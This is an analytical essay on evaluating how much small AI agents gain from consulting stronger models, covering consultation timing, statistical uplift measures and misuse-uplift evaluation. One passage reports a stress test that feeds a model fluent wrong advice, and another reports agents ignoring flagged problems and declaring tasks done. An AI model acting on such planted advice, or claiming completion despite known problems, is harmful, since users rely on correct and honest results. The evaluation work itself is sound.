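It is tempting to skip the control and compare the runs that consulted with the runs that did not. The invented figures could break down like this over 100 tasks:

| With access, the executor | Tasks | Solved without access | Solved with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consults | 60 | 9 | 21 |
| Does not consult | 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 47 |

On the 60 tasks where the model consulted, consultation raised success from 15% to 35% (21/60). Comparing those runs with the ones that had access but did not consult, which succeeded 65% of the time (26/40), makes consultation appear to lower success by 30 percentage points. Comparing them with the harness-only average, also 35%, makes it appear useless.

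Both comparisons fail because the executor requests advice more often on harder tasks. It also has more chances to request advice in a long run, and a run is often long because it is going badly.

Adjusting for difficulty removes the bias only as far as the evaluator can measure difficulty, and the wording of a task is a poor guide. *SWE-Router*, which describes a system for choosing between a cheap and an expensive model on software tasks, points out that similar bug reports can require either fixing a small typo or changing several modules. The system therefore lets the cheap model work for a few turns before choosing. The small model's success rate on each task in separate harness-only runs is a better measure of difficulty, but it doesn't capture variation between trials. The same model may solve a task easily in one trial and get stuck in the next, and it will tend to ask for advice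 in the trial where it is stuck.

### Scoring every question both ways

On short questions, the evaluator can have the model answer each one with and without help, so the comparison does not depend on which questions the model would have chosen to ask about. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) used this method with small models that could read the replies of six other small models. The gain on a question is +1 if only the helped answer is right, −1 if only the unaided answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

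BaRe-Mem itself is a memory of how reliable each advisor has been on similar questions. It feeds a rule for deciding whether to use the advice. The expected accuracy with advice is

A(T) = T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

Here T is the estimated reliability of the most trustworthy reply, ρ is the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, κ is its estimated accuracy alone, and δ is the accuracy it loses to bad advice. The model uses the advice if A(T) is at least κ. When ρ is greater than κ and δ is positive, this means

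T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

With invented values of 0.8 for ρ and 0.2 for δ, a model that is right 60% of the time without advice should use advice when T is at least 0.5, and the threshold rises to 0.67 for a model that is right 70% of the time.

Feng and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the replies with fluent wrong answers. Qwen3-14B alone scored 66.5% on the harder of two sets of benchmarks. The table compares a version that always used the advice, weighted by the memory, with the full version, which could fall back on its own answer.

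| Share of replies replaced | Always uses advice | Can decline advice | Questions on which it used advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 21% |

The option to decline added half a point with the original replies and almost 14 points after the researchers replaced all of them. A small model's gain from judging advice well therefore depends on how often the advice would harm it, and that skill will barely affect the score in a test with a reliable advisor.

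The fall from 90% to 21% is in how often the model used advice, not how often it requested it. The reliability estimate depends on the content of the replies, so the model must receive them before deciding whether to use them, and declining advice does not save the cost of requesting it. The memory must also record which earlier answers were right. Feng and colleagues found a clear improvement with checked results for about 170 questions, under 1% of the total, but none of their advisors was a frontier model and none of these tests involved a long agent run.

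### ARIA's design and results

Sowietzki and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who call their controller ARIA, ran the most informative experiment on timing in long runs. The executor was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. Both ran in Magentic-One, an existing workflow in which an orchestrator gives the executor its instructions.

The advice entered the run differently at each of the controller's three decision moments, or contact points:

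- Before the executor's next instruction, the workflow appended the advice to that instruction.
- When progress stalled, the advice arrived before the orchestrator made a new plan.
- Just before delivery, the advisor reviewed the solution. If it judged the run to be off track, the workflow allowed one more cycle of revision.

The advisor saw the task and the whole run so far but could not use tools. Each run allowed at most four consultations.

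ARIA is a lookup table with 24 entries, one for each combination of four stages of a run, three kinds of evidence (no output yet, clean output or an error) and whether the executor has already had advice. The researchers filled in the table from about 150 training runs on SWE-bench and slightly more on each of Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. A training run earned a reward of 1 for success and lost a small amount for each consultation, about 0.03 on SWE-bench. They then froze the table and tested it on different tasks: 50 from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40 telecom customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. They ran every condition on its tasks three times, with different random seeds.

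These are the mean success rates:

| Condition | When the advisor gives advice | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor only | Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Plan | At the first contact point only | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| Random | At random contact points | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Orchestrator's choice | When the orchestrator selects the advisor | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
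| Always | At every contact point, up to four | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Heuristic | Near the start and end, and on stalls | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| ARIA | When the learned table selects it | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Advisor only | The advisor does the task itself | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

Three more conditions routed whole tasks between the two models. AutoMix, the best of them on SWE-bench, solved 52.0% of the 50 tasks but cost $59.68, compared with $45.90 for using Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and $22.09 for ARIA.

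### What random timing isolates

The comparison between ARIA and random timing is the strongest part of the design. In the random condition, the model consulted with a probability of 0.49 at each SWE-bench contact point, which the researchers calculated in advance from ARIA's rate. This produced 2.53 consultations per run, against 2.78 for ARIA. Both conditions used the same models and form of advice, and a similar amount of it, so most of the 20-point difference must come from where in the run the consultations fell. The standard deviations across the three repeats were 2.0 points for random timing and 3.5 for ARIA.

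The evidence for timing is weaker on the other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA led random timing by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each condition. It tied with the simple heuristic, although each solved 12 runs that the other failed. On τ²-bench, ARIA led random timing by 7.5 points, but the random condition made 12% fewer consultations.

Consulting at every contact point solved 34.0% of SWE-bench tasks, against ARIA's 48.0%, mostly because of the limit on consultations rather than too much advice. A rule that always consults uses its four calls at the first four contact points, so a long run has none left for the end. When the researchers raised the limit to ten, success rose by 20.7 points to 54.7%, which is higher than ARIA, but this took nearly twice as many consultations as ARIA made and cost about $28 for the 50 tasks. On τ²-bench, the higher limit lowered success.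 Good timing thus helps most when consultations are scarce, and an evaluator who reports its benefit should also report the limit.

Matching randomly timed requests to the total number of requests leaves one ambiguity, which a study of a much simpler task illustrates. In *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction*, Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) had models of about 4 billion parameters judge whether one remark in a conversation caused the emotion expressed in another. The small model could send about 10% of these yes-or-no questions to an expert model with at least 27 billion parameters, and it sent the ones where its own judgment was closest to the cut-off between yes and no.

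The score was F1, which combines the share of true pairs a model finds with the share of its proposed pairs that are true. Asking about borderline cases scored 2.3 to 3.4 points higher than asking the same number of random questions in each conversation. Matching the random questions on the small model's own answer and the distance between the two remarks as well reduced the lead to between 1.4 and 2.0 points. So part of the original lead came from choosing the right kinds of question rather than the right individual questions.

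The same could be true of ARIA. On SWE-bench, 53.5% of its consultations came at delivery. The heuristic, which also asks near the end, came within 7 points of ARIA's score with almost the same number of consultations. A random control with the same number of calls at each stage would show whether the rest of the table improves on a rule of asking before delivery.

### Randomising single decisions

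ARIA's training runs provide a second test of timing that also avoids the bias from more frequent consultation in harder runs. During training, the controller made some of its choices at random and recorded the probability of consulting each time. The researchers could compare decisions to consult with decisions to carry on within the same entry of the table. To correct for the imbalance between the two choices, they weighted each decision by 1 divided by the probability of the choice made. If the controller had an 80% chance of consulting, a consultation counts 1.25 times and a decision to carry on counts 5 times.

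The clearest effects were at delivery. On SWE-bench, a consultation at that point raised the chance of success by 54 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 85) when the executor had received no earlier advice and its latest output was clean. When it had received earlier advice, the gain was 24 points with clean output (4 to 45) and 32 points after an error (5 to 55). These figures are for the training tasks, and the intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Of 35 intervals, 11 excluded zero, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

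Consultations have to be judged by the final result, because judging them by the next step can make a useful one look harmful. In the middle of a run, when the last output contained an error and the executor had already had advice, another consultation made an error-free next step 35 points less likely (6 to 56) but raised final success by an estimated 23 points (−3 to 46). Advice may lead the executor into harder work that produces more errors before it improves the result.

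### The second chance before delivery

If the advisor objects during a consultation at delivery, the run gets another cycle of revision as well as the advice. ARIA averaged about 1.5 consultations at delivery per SWE-bench run, so some runs must have reached that point more than once. The appendices, which set out the rules for each condition, describe no equivalent for the executor alone, whose workflow continues to delivery.

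The executor-only run is therefore not quite a harness-only run, and the 30-point gap between it and ARIA includes any gain from the extra cycle. Part of the 20-point gap between random timing and ARIA may also come from that cycle, because random timing offers the second chance only when a consultation happens to fall at delivery. The 54-point effect at delivery also includes any gain from the extra cycle. Some of the credit belongs to the advisor, which has to recognise that a solution is wrong, but Gemini 3 Flash might recognise some of its own failures if the workflow stopped it and prompted it to check.

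The missing control is a run in which Flash reviews its own solution before delivery and can revise it once. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to expect this review to find errors. It describes a review agent that Cognition, which makes coding agents, runs on the work of its agent Devin. The review agent catches an average of two bugs per set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan reports that review works best when the reviewer starts without the first agent's context. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and Yan does not compare finished work with and without the review.

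The experiment did not test Flash with advice from Flash itself, Flash alone at high effort, or Flash alone with the additional $10.61 that ARIA cost. It gives good evidence that timing matters on SWE-bench, but much weaker evidence that the advice had to come from a stronger model.

### When the executor decides for itself

In the condition where the orchestrator decided when to ask for advice, it could call the advisor at any point but did so only 0.41 times per SWE-bench run on average. Neither the orchestrator nor the executor had a learned rule for asking. Of the calls whose timing within a run the researchers could determine, 77% came in the final third, compared with 47% for ARIA.

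Success rose 11.3 points above the executor-only run. At most 41% of the runs can have included a consultation. If access to the advisor had no effect on the other runs, those with a consultation gained an average of at least 11.3 / 0.41 ≈ 28 points. The few calls may have been very helpful. But adding the advisor to the list of agents may also have changed how the orchestrator managed the other runs, and some of the rise may be chance, since the standard deviations were about 4 points in both conditions.

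Cognition had similar trouble with a tool it calls "smart friend", which lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one. According to Yan, pairing Cognition's SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed only a small part of the performance gap between them, because SWE-1.5 was not good enough at choosing when to consult the stronger model or what to ask it. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what the company wanted. The tool worked well when both models were at the frontier, where the decision to consult depended less on whether a task was too hard and more on which model was better at a particular part of it.

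Yan gives no success rates for the tool and no control runs, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from poor requests. The account does suggest which parts of a request an evaluator should fix in advance. Cognition found it better to send the whole context than a selection, and to have the small model ask a broad question, such as what to do next. If the small model had never opened an important file, the best reply was an instruction to read it and ask again, which would be impossible with a limit of one consultation.

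Yan also suggests requiring at least one call. Every run then consults the frontier model, so the effect of access equals the effect of use, and harder runs are no longer overrepresented among those that consult. But the result measures the gain from compulsory advice. A small model that chooses whether to ask may gain less because it asks too seldom, or more if compulsory advice disrupts runs that were going well.

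### Advice that arrives and is ignored

Uptake is whether the executor acts on the advice it receives. To study it, Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model assign a main cause to each failed run. On SWE-bench, ignored input was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures. The share was 16% with random timing, 47% with the heuristic, and 71% when the executor got advice at every contact point with a limit of ten.

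This rise is partly due to a drop in failures where the system did not notice that its solution was wrong. These fell from 70 with random timing to 26 with ARIA, so any other cause would make up a larger share. But the number of failures from ignored input also rose, from roughly 17 to 45. ARIA gives much of its advice at delivery, where the executor ignored it most often, in 36% to 40% of cases. On τ²-bench, the executor ignored advice in less than 7% of cases at every stage.

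The 58% is a rough figure because Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the advice and assigned the causes, and a human reader agreed with its assignments on only seven of the ten ARIA runs checked. The basic pattern still looks sound. In every advised run in the human sample where the last consultation had flagged a problem, the executor received the warning, corrected nothing and declared the task finished.

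Some of the advice that Flash ignored in 58% of failed runs was probably wrong, or beyond what Flash could carry out. If following the advice had made all those runs succeed, ARIA's success rate would have been 48 + 0.58 × 52 = 78%, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 62% when it did the work itself.

Reading transcripts can also overstate uptake, because the executor might have done what the advisor recommended anyway. If the advisor recommends running the tests, the evaluator can continue the saved run many times with the advice and many times without it, and count how often the executor runs them. If it does so in 70% of the continuations with advice and 45% of those without, the advice raised the rate by 25 percentage points.

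Uptake adds another factor to the invented example at the start. If the executor consults in 60% of runs, acts on the advice in half of those, and gains 40 points when it does, the effect of access is 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 = 12 points, assuming that ignored advice has no effect. Raising uptake to three quarters would add 6 points if the newly followed advice were just as useful, though it may not be. Executors probably follow the advice that is easiest to carry out, so comparing runs where the executor followed advice with runs where it ignored it brings back the selection bias of comparing runs where it asked with runs where it did not.

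When a formula combines the two models' judgments, researchers can vary uptake while keeping the questions fixed. Pan and colleagues found that adopting the expert's answer beat averaging the two models' scores by 0.1 to 0.6 F1 points, a much smaller gain than they got from choosing better questions. Researchers can't set an agent's uptake directly. The nearest equivalent is a harness rule requiring the executor to carry out each recommendation or give a reason for rejecting it. The harness-only run would then need a matching rule for the executor's own plans.

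Developers can also train the small model to request advice and use it, as Kon and colleagues (2026) did with SWE-Protégé. Such training can change the model's requests, its use of the answers and its own ability. Comparing the model's performance without advice before and after training shows the change in ability. To separate the effect of better requests from that of better use of the answers, the evaluator can repeat the advised runs with consultations at fixed moments for both versions. If the trained version still gains more from advice, it has become better at using the answers.

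## Calculating the uplift and its uncertainty

The evaluator calculates the uplift from the success rate of each run. The usual measures of uplift can rank the same results differently. Each measure also needs a margin of error, because some reported gains from consultation are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same unchanged system.

### Five measures

Let H, A and F be the success rates of the harness-only, advised and frontier-alone runs, and let C_H, C_A and C_F be their costs.

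- point difference = A − H
- odds ratio = [A / (1 − A)] / [H / (1 − H)]
- gap recovered = (A − H) / (F − H)
- cost share = (C_A − C_H) / (C_F − C_H)
- excess recovery = gap recovered − cost share

One example is ARIA, a controller that decides when Gemini 3 Flash consults Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the SWE-bench tasks, Flash alone solved 18% for $11.48, Flash with ARIA solved 48% for $22.09, and Pro alone solved 62% for $45.90.

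- point difference = 48 − 18 = 30 points
- odds ratio = (0.48 / 0.52) / (0.18 / 0.82) = 4.2
- gap recovered = (48 − 18) / (62 − 18) = 68.2%
- cost share = (22.09 − 11.48) / (45.90 − 11.48) = 30.8%
- excess recovery = 0.682 − 0.308 = 0.37

The odds (successes per failure) rose from 0.22 to 0.92. The cost share counts only spending above the cost of Flash alone, so it is lower than ARIA's total cost as a share of Pro's, which is 48.1%.

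Excess recovery compares consultation with a router that assigns tasks at random. If the router sent 30.8% of the tasks to Pro and the rest to Flash, it would on average recover 30.8% of the gap for 30.8% of the extra cost, so its excess recovery would be zero. Recovering 68.2% of the gap by random routing would cost $34.95, $12.86 more than ARIA. A positive value means that consultation beats random routing, but a good router might beat it too.

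Both ratios can fall outside the range 0 to 1. AutoMix, the routing method that cost more than using Pro for everything, recovered 77% of the gap, but its cost share was 1.40 and its excess recovery was −0.63.

### When the reference scores are close

Gap recovered divides by F − H, so it becomes unstable when the small model is already nearly as good as the frontier model. For example, if the true scores are 60% for the harness-only run, 62% with advice and 64% for the frontier model, advice recovers half the gap. But if the frontier-alone run happens to score 3 points too low, the same 2-point gain is 200% of the gap, and if it scores 3 points too high, the gain is 29% of the gap. If the frontier-alone run scores below 60%, the result is negative even though the advice helped. In the ARIA example, where the gap is 44 points, a 3-point error in Pro's score would only change gap recovered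 from 68.2% to 73% or 64%.

ARIA's figure still has a wide margin. Across three runs, Sowietzki and colleagues report standard deviations of 4.0 points for Flash alone, 3.5 for ARIA and 7.2 for Pro. Dividing by √3 gives standard errors of 2.3, 2.0 and 4.2 points for the averages. If G is the gap recovered and the errors are independent, its standard error is approximately

SE(G) = √[SE(A)² + G² × SE(F)² + (1 − G)² × SE(H)²] / (F − H)

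The standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 84%. Most of the uncertainty comes from Pro's own score, which doesn't depend on advice. The interval is too narrow, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well and a different set of 50 tasks would have given different scores.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points, and one that starts at 5% may be too weak to finish the task even with good advice. In this invented example, advice triples the odds of success for three small models, and the frontier model scores 97%.

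| Small model | Harness-only | Advised | Point difference | Odds ratio | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 | 3 | 9% |
| Middling | 50% | 75% | 25 | 3 | 53% |
| Strong | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3 | 92% |

The middling model gained the most points, the strong model closed the largest share of its gap, and all three gained equally by odds ratio. A claim that one small model benefits more from advice than another may therefore reflect only the models' different starting scores.

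In ARIA's results, which benchmark had the larger gain depends on the measure. The solve rate rose by 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 21 on τ²-bench, where Flash already solved 72.5% of the tasks alone. But the odds ratio was higher on τ²-bench, at 5.3 compared with 4.2 on SWE-bench.

The case for using odds comes from the Rasch model, a standard model of test results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

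Here p is the chance that a system solves a task, θ is the system's ability and z is the task's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits this model to the results of 134 systems on 500 tasks. On results left out of the fitting, the model gave the success a higher probability than the failure in about 94% of pairs containing one of each. Advice that raises θ by 1.1 multiplies the odds of success on every task by e^1.1, or about 3.

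That good fit does not show that advice works by raising θ. Advice that supplies a missing fact may greatly improve success on a few tasks and leave the rest unchanged. The odds ratio of two overall success rates also understates the ratio on individual tasks when their difficulty varies. A score of zero from a model that never managed to operate the harness is uninformative on any scale. An evaluator comparing small models should report the raw scores with any ratio, and choose tasks on which each model starts well away from 0% and 100%.

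### Pairing the runs task by task

Both runs use the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task. *Matching Frontier Code Agents with Lightweight Models via Multi-Model Consultation* (Ghanta and Paladugu, 2026) provides the counts needed for this. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks alone and again with Polydev, a tool that sends a question to GPT 5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and combines their replies. According to the preprint, Ghanta works for Polydev AI, which makes the tool.

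| | Solved with consultation | Not solved with consultation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without consultation | 283 | 40 | 323 |
| Not solved without consultation | 50 | 127 | 177 |
| Total | 333 | 167 | 500 |

Haiku solved 64.6% of the tasks alone and 66.6% with consultation. The 283 tasks solved both ways and the 127 solved neither way cancel out, so the gain depends only on the other 90:

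gain = (50 − 40) / 500 = 2.0 points

McNemar's test asks whether those 90 tasks split more unevenly than chance would explain. If consultation made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

χ² = (50 − 40)² / (50 + 40) = 1.11

which gives p = 0.29. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 would turn up 29% of the time by chance. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 0.34.

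The standard error of the gain uses the same counts:

SE = √[(50 + 40) − (50 − 40)² / 500] / 500 = 1.9 points

An approximate 95% interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.9, or −1.7 to 5.7 points. If we treated the two runs as unrelated samples, the interval would be −3.9 to 7.9 points. Pairing narrows the interval here as much as using two and a half times as many tasks would, because it removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

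The result is compatible with no gain but doesn't show that there is none. To test for that, Liu and Han check whether a 90% interval fits entirely inside a margin, such as 5 points either way. For Haiku the 90% interval is −1.1 to 5.1 points, so these data cannot quite rule out a gain of 5 points, which many developers would pay for.

Reading transcripts closely can make the consultations look much more helpful than this net result does. Ghanta and Paladugu judged that 43.4% of the 655 consultations supplied a key insight and that another 30.2% confirmed the existing plan. But the advised run solved only 10 more tasks than the unadvised run overall, and it failed 40 that the unadvised run had solved. Haiku might also have found some of the insights by itself.

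### How many tasks a small gain needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the number of tasks is approximately

n = 7.85 × D / δ²

where D is the share of tasks on which the runs disagree, δ is the gain to detect, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The two Haiku runs disagreed on 90 of 500 tasks, or 18%. To detect 2 points at that rate takes 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.02² ≈ 3,500 tasks, seven times as many as the benchmark contains. A gain of 5 points needs about 565 tasks and a gain of 10 points about 140.

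The formula overstates the test's ability to detect differences on small sets of tasks, where there are few disagreements between runs. For example, two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks disagree on about six, and even five disagreements that all go the same way give an exact p-value of 0.06. Liu and Han calculate that no difference on those 45 tasks, however large, would have an 80% chance of being detected. Many comparisons of advised agents use sets of about this size, so they can show only large effects unless the evaluator repeats the runs.

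### Why 74.6% is not the uplift

Ghanta and Paladugu's headline is that Haiku achieves 74.6%, matching the 74.4% of the larger Claude 4.5 Opus. To get this figure, they count a task as solved if either the unadvised or the advised run solved it:

(283 + 40 + 50) / 500 = 74.6%

The 74.6% score comes from using the benchmark's own tests to choose which of the two attempts to keep. A developer fixing a new bug does not have those tests, so the score is an upper limit on what the two attempts could deliver. The preprint labels it as an upper limit, but its conclusion still describes the rise from 64.6% to 74.6% as a 10-point improvement through consultation.

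For any two runs, the best-of-two score equals their average plus half their disagreement rate. Here that is 65.6 + 18/2 = 74.6. Of the 10-point rise over the unadvised run, 1 point comes from the higher average, and the other 9 would arise from any two runs that disagree on 18% of tasks.

Ghanta and Paladugu call the lack of a control with two unadvised attempts, scored in the same way, their most significant methodological gap. They explain that a second attempt would have produced identical results because they had set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. In practice, the results would probably have differed. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten reruns of one agent on the same benchmark had a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

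Their own reruns allow a rough guess at what the control would have scored. On most of SWE-bench Verified, two runs of an unchanged agent disagreed on between 6% and 13% of tasks, depending on the model. If Haiku behaved similarly, two unadvised attempts would score between 67.6% (64.6 + 3) and 71.1% (64.6 + 6.5). The pair that includes consultation would then be 3.5 to 7 points ahead. If Haiku's reruns disagreed on 20% of tasks, that pair would have no lead.

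Ghanta and Paladugu calculate instead that two attempts would reach 87.5% if their failures were independent (1 − 0.354²). They rightly don't expect this, since a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. But the control could score anywhere from 64.6% to 87.5%, so only running it can show whether it would score above or below 74.6%.

Best-of-two scoring also rewards inconsistency, since more variation between runs could raise the score without either run improving. Vibe Kanban's *scoring 71 on swe bench verified in half the steps* describes, informally and without figures, an agent that could consult other agents based on OpenAI's o3. It consulted them extensively but solved no more problems, and its results became more variable.

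The comparison with Opus has the same flaw, because Haiku gets two attempts and Opus gets one. The Opus score comes from the official SWE-bench leaderboard, which lists many kinds of system, including simple agent loops and systems that make several attempts. SWE-bench keeps a separate view for comparing language models. Ghanta and Paladugu also estimated the cost of Opus from typical token use on the leaderboard, so their claimed 62% saving is not based on a measured cost.

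### Did the settings match?

The 2-point gain measures the uplift from consultation only if the two Haiku runs were otherwise identical, which is plausible but not established. The preprint lists one group of settings that appears to cover both runs, with limits of 128,000 thinking tokens and 250 turns, and a temperature of zero. However, its list of files names different configurations for the runs and assigns the 250-turn setting to the folder with the advised results. The preprint also does not print the full prompts side by side.

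Other figures in the preprint don't add up:

- The table of results by software project covers 442 tasks, not 500, and includes only 54 of the 90 tasks on which the runs disagreed.
- Dividing each run's total turns by its average per task gives 666 tasks for the unadvised run and 655 for the advised one. Some tasks may have had more than one attempt, and if so, the rule for choosing which attempt to count could matter more than a net gain of 10 tasks.
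- Consulting GPT alone is said to solve 5 more tasks, Gemini alone 2 more, and both together 10 more, which Ghanta and Paladugu call a synergistic effect. Their appendix lists 100 tasks for each single-advisor test and 500 for the test with both. As rates, the gains would be 5, 2 and 2 points.

The starting score is also uncertain. CodeSOTA's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a third-party listing, reports 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than either Polydev run. *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)*, a Princeton listing, reports 44% on a smaller version of the benchmark with a general-purpose harness. Neither score can replace the control because the harnesses and tasks differ, but the higher one suggests that a better harness might raise Haiku's score more than Polydev did.

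Haiku's starting score also changes the share of the gap that consultation recovers. The gap between Haiku's 64.6% and the leaderboard's 74.4% for Opus is 9.8 points, and consultation recovers 20% of it. Even if the Opus score were exact, the interval for that share would run from −17% to 58%. If Haiku had started at 73.3%, the gap would be 1.1 points and the measure would be useless.

Grading errors add uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* marks the benchmark as flawed and scores only 484 of its 500 tasks. Ghanta and Paladugu cite a finding that 7.8% of the code changes that pass the benchmark's tests fail the developers' own tests. At that rate, about 26 of the 333 advised successes would be false. Such errors cancel out if they affect both runs equally, but a small imbalance could account for the whole gain.

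### Repeating the runs

One pair of runs can mislead even when the statistical test is sound. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on their larger pool of 445 scored tasks. In the first round, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple comparisons), so an evaluator who ran only that round would have reported a harness effect. Over both rounds, the difference was 1.8 points, and no pair of harnesses differed significantly.

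Chance alone can produce a result like this. McNemar's test also assumes that each task varies independently, but some disturbances affect a whole run. If a provider's service is worse one evening, many tasks may fail together, and the p-value will be too small. Only repeats on different days can reveal this. Repeats also show how much scores vary between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs of the same system has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, about the size of Polydev's gain.

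Repeated runs can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. If all the disagreement between the Haiku runs were random, seven runs of each set-up on the 500 tasks would be as informative as one run of each on 3,500 tasks. But if consultation reliably helps on some tasks and hurts on others, repeated runs won't reduce the uncertainty from that variation, and an evaluator who wants to generalise will need more tasks.

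Several runs of one task are not several independent tasks. ARIA's three runs on 50 tasks make 150 attempts, but if every task gave the same result each time, the last 100 would add no information. Treating all 150 as independent would then make the standard error too small by a factor of √3. Resampling by task, a form of the bootstrap, avoids this:

1. For each task, average the results of the advised runs and subtract the average of the harness-only runs.
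2. Draw tasks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the benchmark. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

The same procedure works for gap recovered if the evaluator includes the frontier-alone results for each drawn task and recalculates the whole ratio. If F − H is near or below zero in a noticeable share of the samples, the ratio has no useful interval, and the point difference is the better measure.

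### Fixing the main comparison in advance

The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Ghanta and Paladugu report results for 12 software projects, eight types of task and several versions of the system, and they acknowledge that they made no formal correction for multiple comparisons.

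The evaluator should therefore name one primary comparison before seeing any scores, normally the advised run's score minus the harness-only run's score, in points, on a stated set of tasks. The evaluator should also decide in advance how many runs to do, how to treat crashed attempts, how to calculate the interval, and what the smallest gain that would matter is. Any other comparison is exploratory, and a striking result from one needs to be confirmed in a fresh run. If Ghanta and Paladugu had chosen this primary comparison as their headline, their headline result would have been a gain of 2.0 points.

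An evaluator can decide the smallest gain that matters before running anything, but it is easy to leave this until later. Liu and Han first set their margin for calling two harnesses equivalent at 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after running the larger pool, because that was about the smallest difference the pool could detect. They disclose the change, which made their own claim harder to support. However, the smallest difference a set of tasks can detect isn't necessarily the smallest a user would notice or pay for.

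## Measuring what frontier access adds to misuse risk

A developer can use an advisor's price to decide how large a gain would justify paying for it. An evaluator of misuse risk has to consider the harm that could follow and measure how much more someone who intends that harm could do with access to a frontier model than without it. The situation without access is the counterfactual, and published studies differ widely in what they include in it.

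### What the person already has

A realistic counterfactual in 2026 includes the public internet, a good harness and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The matching baseline is a harness-only run of the open-weight model.

The table adds to the earlier invented scores, using harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. With advice from the frontier model, the person succeeds 52% of the time.

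| What the person has without frontier access | Success rate (invented) | Apparent addition from frontier access |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | 47 points |
| Internet and an open-weight model in minimal software | 20% | 32 points |
| Internet and an open-weight model in a good harness | 35% | 17 points |

For someone who already has the harness and the open-weight model, the first two baselines overstate the addition by 30 and 15 points.

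A poorly tuned advised run causes the opposite error. If the prompt rarely gets the small model to ask for advice, or the token budget is too small, the run might score 44%, and frontier access would seem to add only 9 points. Token budgets can matter a great deal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research of GPT-5.3 Codex on security tasks. With two million tokens, the model could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and with ten million, 10.5 hours. A determined person can also keep tuning long after the evaluator has stopped.

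The two errors can partly cancel. Subtracting the 20% baseline from the badly tuned 44% gives 24 points, which looks reasonable even though both runs are wrong.

The risk can be high even when frontier advice adds little, because someone whose harness-only run scores 85% is already dangerous without it. The evaluator should therefore report the harness-only score alongside the difference that the advice makes. Judging each new model only against what is already available is also dangerous, because five releases that each add 4 points may all look acceptable even though together they raise the success rate by 20 points.

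Studies of misuse that combines models have found that two models together can do more than either can alone, so testing each one separately can miss the added risk.

### The case for measuring harmful capability uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that the usual safety tests don't measure how much access to a model adds to misuse risk. Benchmarks test the model by itself. Expert raters judge its answers but don't try to use them. Red teams, who try to draw harmful content out of a model, usually stop once they have it and rarely check what a person could have done with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

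They recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone condition corresponds to the frontier-alone run, and shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's work. If H is the score of people alone, M the score of the model alone and HM the score of people with the model, their two measures are

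uplift ratio U = HM / H

synergy ratio S = HM / max(H, M)

The uplift ratio, U, is easy to explain but unstable when few people succeed unaided. If nobody does, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial this warning may be false, because even when none of ten people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. Two of the trials they review had only eight or ten people per condition.

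They propose reversing some statistical practices of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. A trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Corrections for multiple comparisons should be lenient. A developer who claims that a model adds little should have to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

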